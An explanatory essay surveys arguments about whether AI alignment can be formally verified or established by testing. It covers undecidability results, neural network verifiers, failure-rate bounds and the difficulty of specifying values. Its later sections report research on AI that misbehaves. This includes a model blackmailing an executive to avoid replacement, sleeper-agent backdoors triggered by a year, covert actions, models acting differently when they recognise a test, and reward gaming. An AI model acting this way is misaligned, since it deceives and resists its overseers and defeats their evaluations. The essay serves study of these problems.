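Developers choose which systems to build, so they need proofs only about those systems. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

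Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a superintelligence restricted like that could not help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answers that even an AI better than humans at every task they routinely face would not need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones they carry out.

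CSER has the stronger argument, although its reply leaves out a useful distinction between computing something and acting on the result. In HaltHarm, the isolated run of T is harmless and all the harm comes from the next line. If a designer deletes that line, the remaining program can still run any program, and it is obviously safe. Pérez-Acle relies on the same fact when he counts any program without the forbidden instruction as safe, whatever else it does. The ability to run any program makes safety undecidable only if the results can trigger something harmful.

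Deleting the harmful line from a useful AI agent is much harder. Franco and Gershenson point out that today's agents write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct supervision. A list of approved tools is little protection if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can give it a forbidden program as data. They even treat a chatbot that talks someone into committing a crime as an example of this, with the person as the interpreter.

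Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe how developers might build systems that are aligned from the start. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI. They assume that someone has written a judge J, a program that takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The construction has three steps:

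1. Prove the desired property for a finite set of basic models.
2. Prove that certain ways of combining models preserve the property.
3. Build new systems only by combining those models in those ways, finitely many times.

This produces infinitely many different systems that all have the property. The sorting proof uses the same reasoning, since each insertion keeps the handled part in order. For example, one layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so a network with any finite number of layers also stops. The proof in step 2 is essential because Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely together.

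If a network always stops and its inputs are L bits long, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs, though this takes far too long unless L is small. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the outputs. If M is the original model and o⁺ is some output that the judge accepts for input i, the filtered system F is

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1 \\ o^{+} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

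The judge accepts everything F produces, so nobody needs to understand how M works. M only has to stop, because the judge cannot evaluate an output that M never produces. The guarantee otherwise depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also say that the same method can make a system provably misaligned.

This guarantee does not hold for an agent, which can keep calling a language model forever even though each call stops. The judge may also approve each output without assessing their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take about two weeks on a machine that does a billion billion steps per second. They also suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine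 each one.

Melo and colleagues say that a system that stops is not necessarily aligned, but they claim that guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable. This is true only if the inputs are limited too. A small change to one of Pérez-Acle's constructions shows why. For any program T, one can build a system that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, does harm if T has stopped by then, and stops. This system stops on every input, but it is safe on every input only if T never stops. No checker can therefore judge all such systems correctly. The output filter avoids this problem because it judges each output when it appears.

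### Safe but unprovable

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no procedure can verify every AI system, even if all the systems are finite machines that always stop. The argument relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with some relations between them, such as a set of computers and a record of which ones are connected. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure.

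The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program M, a logician can write a statement φ_M that describes a complete run of M as a finite grid of time steps and memory cells, with M stopping at the end. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if M stops, so

$$\neg\varphi_M \text{ is true in every finite structure} \iff M \text{ never stops}$$

No procedure can list every statement true in all finite structures, because it would eventually confirm, for every program that never stops, that the program never stops, which no procedure can do.

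Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations, and accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether a system is safe on one fixed configuration. But Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI needs a guarantee across all configurations, because it may modify itself and end up in a different one, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a guarantee holds.

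The earlier replies also apply to this argument. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, does not rule out proofs about particular systems. The insertion-sorting proof, for example, covers lists of every finite length, which are an infinite family of finite structures. A designer who wants a system to be safe on every possible configuration can look for a proof of the same kind. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes, as Agarwal does, that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once, but an incomplete one would be enough.

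The paper's other argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let F be a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer can apply. Gödel proved that there are statements F can neither prove nor refute, and that F cannot prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an AGI could be safe even though F cannot prove that it is.

One such system is a machine that works through all the proofs in F, one after another, and does harm if it ever finds a proof of a contradiction. If F is consistent, the machine searches forever and harms nobody. But F cannot prove that the machine is harmless, because that would amount to proving that F is consistent.

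The machine's safety is unprovable only relative to F, and a designer willing to add the axiom "F is consistent" could prove it immediately. The designer could also delete the part that would do harm. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some safe designs have no proof of safety in F, but it doesn't show that the useful ones are among them.

A trained AI is a less contrived worry, because developers do not design its inner workings line by line. It might behave safely for reasons that nobody can turn into a proof, though Gödel's and Trakhtenbrot's results do not show that this happens. A proof might also exist but be too long to find. In either case, a sound checker would reject the system.

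### Yampolskiy's worst case

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects arguments from many fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between things people call impossible because they have a proof from stated axioms and things they call impossible because they can't see any way to do them. Yudkowsky says he always uses the word in the second, weaker sense, but Yampolskiy says he is looking for impossibility that can be proved.

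Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to it would also handle all the easier cases. But failure in the hardest case would not show that the easier ones are unsolvable. He grants that people can already verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and that it is "in every sense fully controllable". He leaves the cases between these two extremes for future work, and they include all the systems that people use now and many they might build later.

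Yampolskiy gives two reasons to put more weight on the hardest case. He predicts that technology will eventually force people to face it. This may be true, but it is a claim about what people will build, and no theorem supports it. He also argues that partial safety has no value when humanity's survival is at stake. This is a strange standard, because a safety measure that cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1% does a great deal of good without providing a guarantee. Yampolskiy's arguments are much stronger against an absolute guarantee than against a probabilistic one. The same is true of his advice, which Alfonseca and colleagues quote, that nobody should ever let an AI out of its confinement.

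### Predicting actions and bounding them

Another argument starts from prediction. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that the alignment problem depends on a more basic *prediction problem*, the problem of predicting what an AI will do, and that this problem may have no solution. Kuhn's *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* gives a shorter version of the argument:

1. To align a system with human values, developers must be able to predict some aspects of its behaviour.
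2. For a sufficiently intelligent system, such predictions may be impossible.
3. Alignment may therefore be impossible for such systems.

Kuhn defends the first step by considering what it means for an AI to have values. If its values are just its tendencies to act, in the sense that rabbits like carrots because they tend to eat them, then knowing its values means predicting its actions. If it learns its values in training, developers have to find out which ones it learned, either by running it, which could be dangerous, or by predicting its behaviour in some other way. Kuhn calls the idea that engineers could build values in directly a "technological fantasy". He adds that training on human feedback doesn't make a system more predictable, because nobody knows in advance whether the feedback will carry over to new situations.

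For the second step, Kuhn uses the halting problem. He considers the objection that the same reasoning would show that nobody can build a reliable calculator. He answers that developers now carry the burden of proof and must at least show that their system will not make use of arbitrary programs. He thinks it is an open question whether a system can be constrained enough to meet this condition and still be generally intelligent.

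That is a fair demand on anyone who claims a guarantee, but it makes the argument much weaker than an impossibility proof. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* offers a more general version of the argument, and its summary does not rely on the halting problem. It argues that an AI's actions become harder to predict as its intelligence grows, until prediction is impossible, and that alignment requires predicting features of the AI such as its actions or goals.

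Developers often don't need to predict what a system will do, as long as they can show that it stays within certain limits. To predict a system f, someone has to know the output f(x) for each input x. To *bound* it, they only need to show that

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad f(x) \in B$$

where B is a set of acceptable outputs. Someone who could predict every move of a top chess program could play as well as it does. But a programmer who plays chess badly can still prove that the program makes only legal moves. Melo and colleagues give an even simpler case, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Nobody may know what number it will give for a new picture, but if its last step forces every number into the range from 0 to 1, the output is always in that range. The aircraft proof by Cleaveland and colleagues is a bound too, since it does not depend on predicting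 the approaching aircraft's decisions.

Kuhn asks only for predictions of "some aspects" of behaviour, and a bound is one such prediction. So he could accept this reply and argue that nobody can prove the bounds that safety requires. A bound is easy to enforce when B is a range of numbers or a list of legal moves, but much harder when B is the set of messages that will not lead to harm, because a message's harm can depend on who reads it and what they do next.

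Even counting failures can be difficult when a system has learned its limits from data and nothing outside it enforces them. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) show that if people can influence a language model only through its prompt, it is in some cases provably impossible even to approximate how many mistakes the model will make when responding to a restricted request. Their result does not apply to a filter that checks each output before anyone receives it.

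## What computation and finite testing can establish

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so the halting theorem does not rule out checking it. But checking can still take far too long, and testing inputs one at a time covers only finitely many of them.

### Checking a network case by case

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function to it, often max(x, 0), called a ReLU. A ReLU is on when it passes a positive sum along unchanged, and off when it outputs zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network does only linear arithmetic. If the property to check is a set of linear inequalities, standard software can quickly find out whether any input that produces that combination violates it. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations, so a program that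 checks them all always determines correctly whether the property holds.

Some on/off combinations of ReLUs never occur. For example, a network that outputs max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) has two ReLUs and so four combinations, but no input turns both on, so a checker can skip that case.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a checker that considers the two cases of a ReLU separately only when it has to. They tried it on 45 prototype networks for the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. They still proved several properties, including that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

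Katz and colleagues also report that the problem is NP-complete. An input that violates the property is quick to confirm, since anyone can run the network on it. But finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to confirm. The reason is that networks can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, every variable is true (1) or false (0), and every clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" becomes one ReLU:

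$$u = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

This unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such unit per clause, plus a few more units to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1. The clause units then add up to zero on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles in a similar way. The competition uses them to test the checkers, because the right answers are known in advance.

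A checker that was fast and correct on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly and so prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So any checker that always gives a correct verdict is probably very slow on some networks. It need not be slow on the network that a developer wants to check, as the aircraft networks show, but developers can't assume that a method that works at one size will work at ten times that size.

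### The networks that current tools can verify

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit was often under two minutes per problem.

Most of these networks are small. Nearly a third of the problems come from one set whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The largest network, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, but it is used in only 18 problems, and in the easiest of these only one pixel may change. Another set uses transformers, the kind of network behind language models, but they are deliberately shallow and narrow, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than two million times as many.

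The properties are modest too. For the small transformers, a tool has to show that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. safeNLP, the set closest to a chatbot, contains sentences such as medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The tool has to prove that the small network gives the right class for every list in a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the language model.

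Larger networks tend to be harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. In one comparison, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of properties for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version.

Checkers can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while the runner-up, which its developers built with an AI coding agent in two months, never did. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, as in the sorting proofs.

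These tools are useful for small controllers and classifiers, but they are very far from proving anything comparable about a whole language model. The competition gives no reason to think that faster computers alone would close the gap.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines the cost of computation with the limits of testing, and argues that no checker for alignment over open-ended inputs can be sound, complete and tractable. Any two are possible:

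- **Sound and complete:** an exact tool like Reluplex, which can take exponential time.
- **Sound and tractable:** a quick method that certifies some safe systems and rejects the rest.
- **Complete and tractable:** a score based on human ratings, which can pass unsafe systems.

The computational half of the argument is that a sound and complete checker cannot always be fast. For finite networks, this follows from NP-completeness if P does not equal NP. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem.

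The statistical half is that a sound and fast checker cannot be complete. The toy system, which answers "yes" to inputs above θ and is aligned if θ is at most 0.05, illustrates this. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 both answer "no" to 0.03 and "yes" to 0.5. Their answers differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06.

Suppose a checker tries n inputs, chosen before anyone picks the cutoff that separates aligned systems from misaligned ones. These inputs leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) somewhere between 0 and 1. Someone can put the cutoff in the middle of that gap. All systems with θ inside the gap then give the same answers, though half of them are aligned and half are not. A sound checker must reject them all, so it wrongly rejects aligned systems over a range at least this wide:

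$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

With nine inputs, that is 5% of all possible settings.

However, a checker that is given the cutoff, 0.05, can do much better with one input. It tries x = 0.05 and certifies the system if the answer is "yes", which happens exactly when θ is below 0.05. The only aligned system it rejects is the one with θ equal to 0.05. A checker that can read θ needs no inputs at all. The toy system therefore doesn't show that the three properties conflict.

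The statistical argument is much stronger for systems that can behave differently on any input. For every aligned system of this kind, there is a misaligned one that gives the same answers to all the inputs a checker has tried. A sound checker that can only ask questions could therefore never certify any such system. This is a serious problem for an outside auditor who can only chat with a model. It does not apply to a developer who can read the parameters, since the two systems have different parameters, but the developer still needs enough computation to work out what the parameters do.

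Agarwal also tests a checker that does read parameters, on a network with 32 ReLUs. The property is that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The checker calculates the range of values that each unit can take. It certified the property on boxes covering up to 49% of this region, but for the whole region it could only show that the output is at least 0.0002. This mostly shows that the method is crude, although Agarwal treats it as confirmation of the trilemma. Calculating with ranges ignores how the units depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, the method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Splitting the region into smaller boxes gives tighter ranges, and the best competition tools use this idea. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so it may violate the property somewhere, in which case certifying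 the whole region would have been wrong.

The trilemma therefore holds for open-ended systems, but it does not rule out a guarantee about one system, which can do without completeness.

### Whether safe systems have zero volume

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that the safe parameter settings of a ReLU network have *measure zero*, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible settings. A line drawn on a dartboard also has measure zero, so a perfectly sharp dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting it. The paper concludes that developers cannot find a safe system.

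In the theorem, a network is safe if it keeps a margin of at least ε between its inputs and the boundary where its decisions change. The proof starts with a safe network and changes its parameters in the direction that shrinks the margin. It relies on the claim that even an arbitrarily small change can push the margin below ε. But according to the same proof, the margin changes continuously with the parameters. If the margin is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, a small enough change leaves it above 0.1. Every network whose margin exceeds ε is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, which together occupy a nonzero volume of parameter space. The proof fails because an arbitrarily small change is enough only for networks whose margin is exactly ε.

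Yao also drew 50,000 simple systems at random and found that 0.372% of them, or about 186, had a hazard probability below 0.01. At that rate, someone picking at random would need roughly 270 tries on average to find one. Yao presents this result as support for the theorem, although the experiment uses a different definition of safety.

Even if safe systems did have measure zero, developers might still find them. A marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, although that point has no area. Yao calculates that searching the settings of a million-parameter network by random sampling would take around 2^1,000,000 samples, but developers train networks by repeatedly adjusting the parameters in a direction that improves a score.

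Yao answers that a generic training path would almost surely miss such a thin target. That is true of a path that ignores the target, but training that rewards safety does not ignore it. The harder problem is finding a score that really rewards safety, and the measure-zero theorem doesn't establish whether one exists.

### What a clean test record proves

Checking safety by random testing is much easier if people accept a small failure rate. Yao shows that checking safety is computationally very hard when a system has m yes-or-no inputs and the permitted failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. At that level, a single bad input among the 2ᵐ possible inputs is enough to fail the system. With a larger permitted rate, testers can draw inputs at random, and the number they need does not depend on the system's size.

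Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If p were higher, a clean record would be even less likely. Testers who follow this procedure will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the system is safe.

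The last column of the table shows how many failures to expect each day if the true rate equals the bound and people use the system a billion times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces 1,000 failures every day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is working instructions for a weapon. Even at a rate of one in a billion, the chance of a day without a failure is only about 37%.

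The 3/n bound also requires that the test inputs come from the same mix as real use, that the system does not change, and that testers notice every failure. If an automated judge misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose inputs at random. If one phrase in a trillion makes a model misbehave, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others.

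### Ultra-reliable software

Safety engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but they found that this still needs far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 10,000, two or more would fail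 together on only about 3 inputs in 100 million. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can show by experiment that the failures are independent enough, because that would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much confidence a clean record gives to someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, then

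$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

With no other evidence, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 10,000, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving a billion. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to reach the highest reliability targets for complex software.

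AI developers can collect trials faster than aircraft engineers, because a trial can be a single answer that takes seconds rather than an hour of operation. A company whose model answers a billion requests a day collects three billion trials in three days. But those trials are real use, so any failures among them have already affected people. Someone also has to judge all three billion answers, and the count has to restart with each new version of the model, because it may fail in new ways.

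### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that testing has a deeper problem, which more trials cannot fix. In *'Interpretability' and 'Alignment' are Fool's Errands* (2025), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Researchers have to work out what a language model has learned from a finite number of observations.
2. For every aligned function that fits these observations, there are infinitely many misaligned ones that fit equally well. For example, a model might behave well until some future condition arises, and then stop.
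3. Researchers therefore can never reliably tell that a model has learned the aligned function.

He concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence people collect. His argument builds on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has seen is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if first observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions equally well.

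Arvan is right about one thing. Let A be the hypothesis that a model always behaves well, and B the hypothesis that it behaves well until a condition that no test creates. Both predict a perfect test record, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid \text{clean tests})}{\Pr(B \mid \text{clean tests})} = \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}$$

Clean tests leave the odds between A and B exactly where they were, whether there are ten of them or ten billion.

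But his conclusion about probability does not follow. There are also infinitely many hypotheses on which the sun stops rising on some future date, and nobody thinks this makes tomorrow's sunrise unlikely. Infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot all have the same probability above zero, since the total would exceed 1. People reasonably give very little weight to a hypothesis that adds an exception for no reason, and nothing in ordinary training would push a model to change its behaviour on an arbitrary date such as 3 March 2031.

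Exceptions to good behavior are much more worrying when there is a reason for a model to learn them. If training rewards a model for looking good when people are checking, "behave well when someone is checking" is a simple rule that fits the training perfectly.

Researchers can also inspect a model's internals, which they cannot do with the laws of nature. The parameters completely determine what the model computes, so A and B describe different networks, and B's network must contain something that detects the condition. Arvan objects that researchers interpret a network's internals from finite observations too. Their findings therefore should not be called proof, but a finding can still change the odds between A and B if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

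Some experiments show that this can work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. This closely resembles the kind of function Arvan describes. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, then showed that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret objective. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not. Researchers had planted the bad behaviour in both cases, and behaviour that arises by itself may be harder to find.

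### Models that recognise a test

There is direct evidence that language models can tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

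Models also sometimes behave differently when they identify a situation as a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They asked it to consider first whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This is a correlation, so something else about those runs could explain part of the difference.

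*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

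This undermines the 3/n bound, which depends on the tests resembling real use. Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying requests from real users. But such tests cover only situations that have already come up, so they provide little evidence of how a model would act the first time it had a real chance to escape human control.

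## Whether alignment can be specified well enough to verify

Proving that an AI system is aligned requires a statement of what alignment means. Programmers agree on a one-line statement of what a sorting program must do, but nobody has written one for alignment, and people disagree about what it should contain.

### What a system could be aligned with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant, "Sell my car by Friday for as much as you can." The brakes are faulty, and she hopes no buyer will ask about them. The table shows how an assistant might respond under each target.

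| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her literal words | Gets the highest price by claiming that the brakes are new |
| Intentions | What she means | Gets a good price without lying, but does not mention the brakes |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Turns down every offer, because she has backed out of selling the car three times |
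| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | Waits a week, because a cheap repair would raise the price a lot |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Keeps the car, because she needs it to get to hospital appointments |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | Tells every buyer about the brakes, even if that lowers the price |

No assistant can do all six, so a proof that it meets one target may also show that it misses another.

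The targets that are easiest to write down tend to be bad ones. Gabriel gives the example of an AI that was supposed to win a racing game but was trained to maximise its score. It drove in circles forever, scoring points without finishing the race. There is at least data on revealed preferences, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and behaviour is weak evidence of what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. People may also have learned to want little because they have had little. Informed preferences can still be malicious, because a rational, well-informed person can want to hurt someone. Interests leave out other people's claims, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel therefore prefers values as the target, but someone has to choose which values, and people disagree about who has the right to choose.

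More than one person usually has a stake in the answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society, and lists ways a system can favour one at another's expense. An assistant favours the user over the buyer if it hides the faulty brakes, and the developer over the user if it steers her to a website that pays the developer a commission. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adds that developers can keep changing an assistant after people have come to rely on it. Whether the assistant serves a user's interests today does not settle what its developer owes her.

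### Großmann's three claims

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment cannot be a property that engineers verify once and for all. He makes three claims:

- Human intentions and values do not define a single, stable target.
- Even for a fixed target, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use.
- Even systems that each meet their target can cause serious harm together.

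Großmann argues that people should judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Some people instead call a system misaligned because something bad happened, but by that definition a system can become misaligned without changing. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer in 2000. Its action would have seemed aligned given the intentions and knowledge of the time, but the definition would make the system misaligned if Transformers later contributed to severe harm. The definition also sets no date by which the verdict is final.

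He is right about this, but it is not an objection to formal verification, which always specifies the property before the proof. It does show that "aligned" and "harmless" are different properties, because a system can meet a target set in advance and still do harm that nobody foresaw.

Whether an AI meets a target such as "do not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen" can also depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet. Großmann describes an AI that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but a new pathogen may later turn out to rely on a very similar interaction.

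### Values that AI can change

People's values change over time, and AI may change them. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*. He suggests, for example, that widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own.

Suppose a reader rates long reports 8 out of 10 and angry gossip 5. After a news assistant shows her mostly gossip for a year, she rates gossip 9 and reports 4. The assistant served her badly by her old ratings but well by her new ones. If the specification uses the new ratings, the assistant can satisfy it by changing her preferences. According to Lange, systems that maximise engagement have an incentive to do this, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If the specification uses the old ratings, the assistant has to ignore even changes that she made after careful thought and would defend.

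Engineers could specify alignment using the ratings a user would have given without the assistant, but nobody can observe those. They could also forbid manipulation, but then they would need to formally distinguish it from persuasion.

Even if what people want changes over time, a specification can describe what they want at a particular date. An engineer could prove that a system meets the standards a company published in 2026. If people later changed their minds, the proof would still be correct, but it would no longer show that the system does what they want.

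### Guarantees for a fixed target

Großmann supports his second claim mostly with worst-case results like those of Agarwal, Yao, Katz and colleagues, and Alfonseca and colleagues, which do not rule out a proof about one particular system. He grants that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions, so his title is stronger than his argument.

He also points out that any written target is only a *proxy* for what people really want. Optimising hard for a proxy can make it a poor guide to the goal. In an experiment he cites by Gao and colleagues, stronger optimisation of a learned reward at first improved performance on a better measure of the goal and then made it worse. This matters for verification because a system that searches hard for high scores may find the places where the specification is wrong.

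### Eckersley's impossibility argument

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that no ranking of outcomes from worse to better can satisfy all of people's strong moral intuitions. If that is right, people who hope to write down such a ranking and verify that a system follows it will have to violate some of those intuitions.

The best-known result of this kind is Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose three friends rank three restaurants ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that every voting method based on such rankings fails at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley thinks AI might escape this result by comparing how strongly different people care, which the voting methods covered by Arrow's theorem cannot do.

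He thinks that results from population ethics are harder to escape. Population ethics asks which outcomes are better when both the number of people and their welfare can vary. Eckersley presents a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius with four conditions, each of which applies if other things are equal:

- **Quality:** there is some equal population of very happy people that is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
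- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** take some well-off people, a low welfare level and any level in between. If enough people live at the low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to live at the level in between.
- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

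A small example shows the conflict. A life stops being worth living at a welfare level of zero, and counts as barely worth living at 3 or less. Suppose that W₁ is a population of the kind Quality describes, and that 990 people are "enough" for Inequality Aversion.

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| W₂ | 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
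| W₃ | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| W₄ | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

W₂ is at least as good as W₁ by Dominance Addition, because the original ten are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. W₃ is at least as good as W₂ by Inequality Aversion. W₄ is better than W₃ by Egalitarian Dominance. But by Quality, W₁ is at least as good as W₄. In symbols,

$$W_1 \preceq W_2 \preceq W_3 \prec W_4 \preceq W_1$$

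so W₁ would have to be better than itself. No consistent ranking satisfies all four conditions.

Giving up one condition removes the contradiction. Without Quality, a designer can rank worlds by total welfare, which satisfies the other three conditions and fits in one line of code. But a huge population with lives barely worth living can then rank above any small, very happy one. Without Dominance Addition, the designer can rank worlds by average welfare and put W₁ first. But adding one person in agony, at −100, to W₁ lowers the average to about 82, while adding 990 people at 1 lowers it to about 2. Given those two options, a system that maximised average welfare would choose to add the person in agony.

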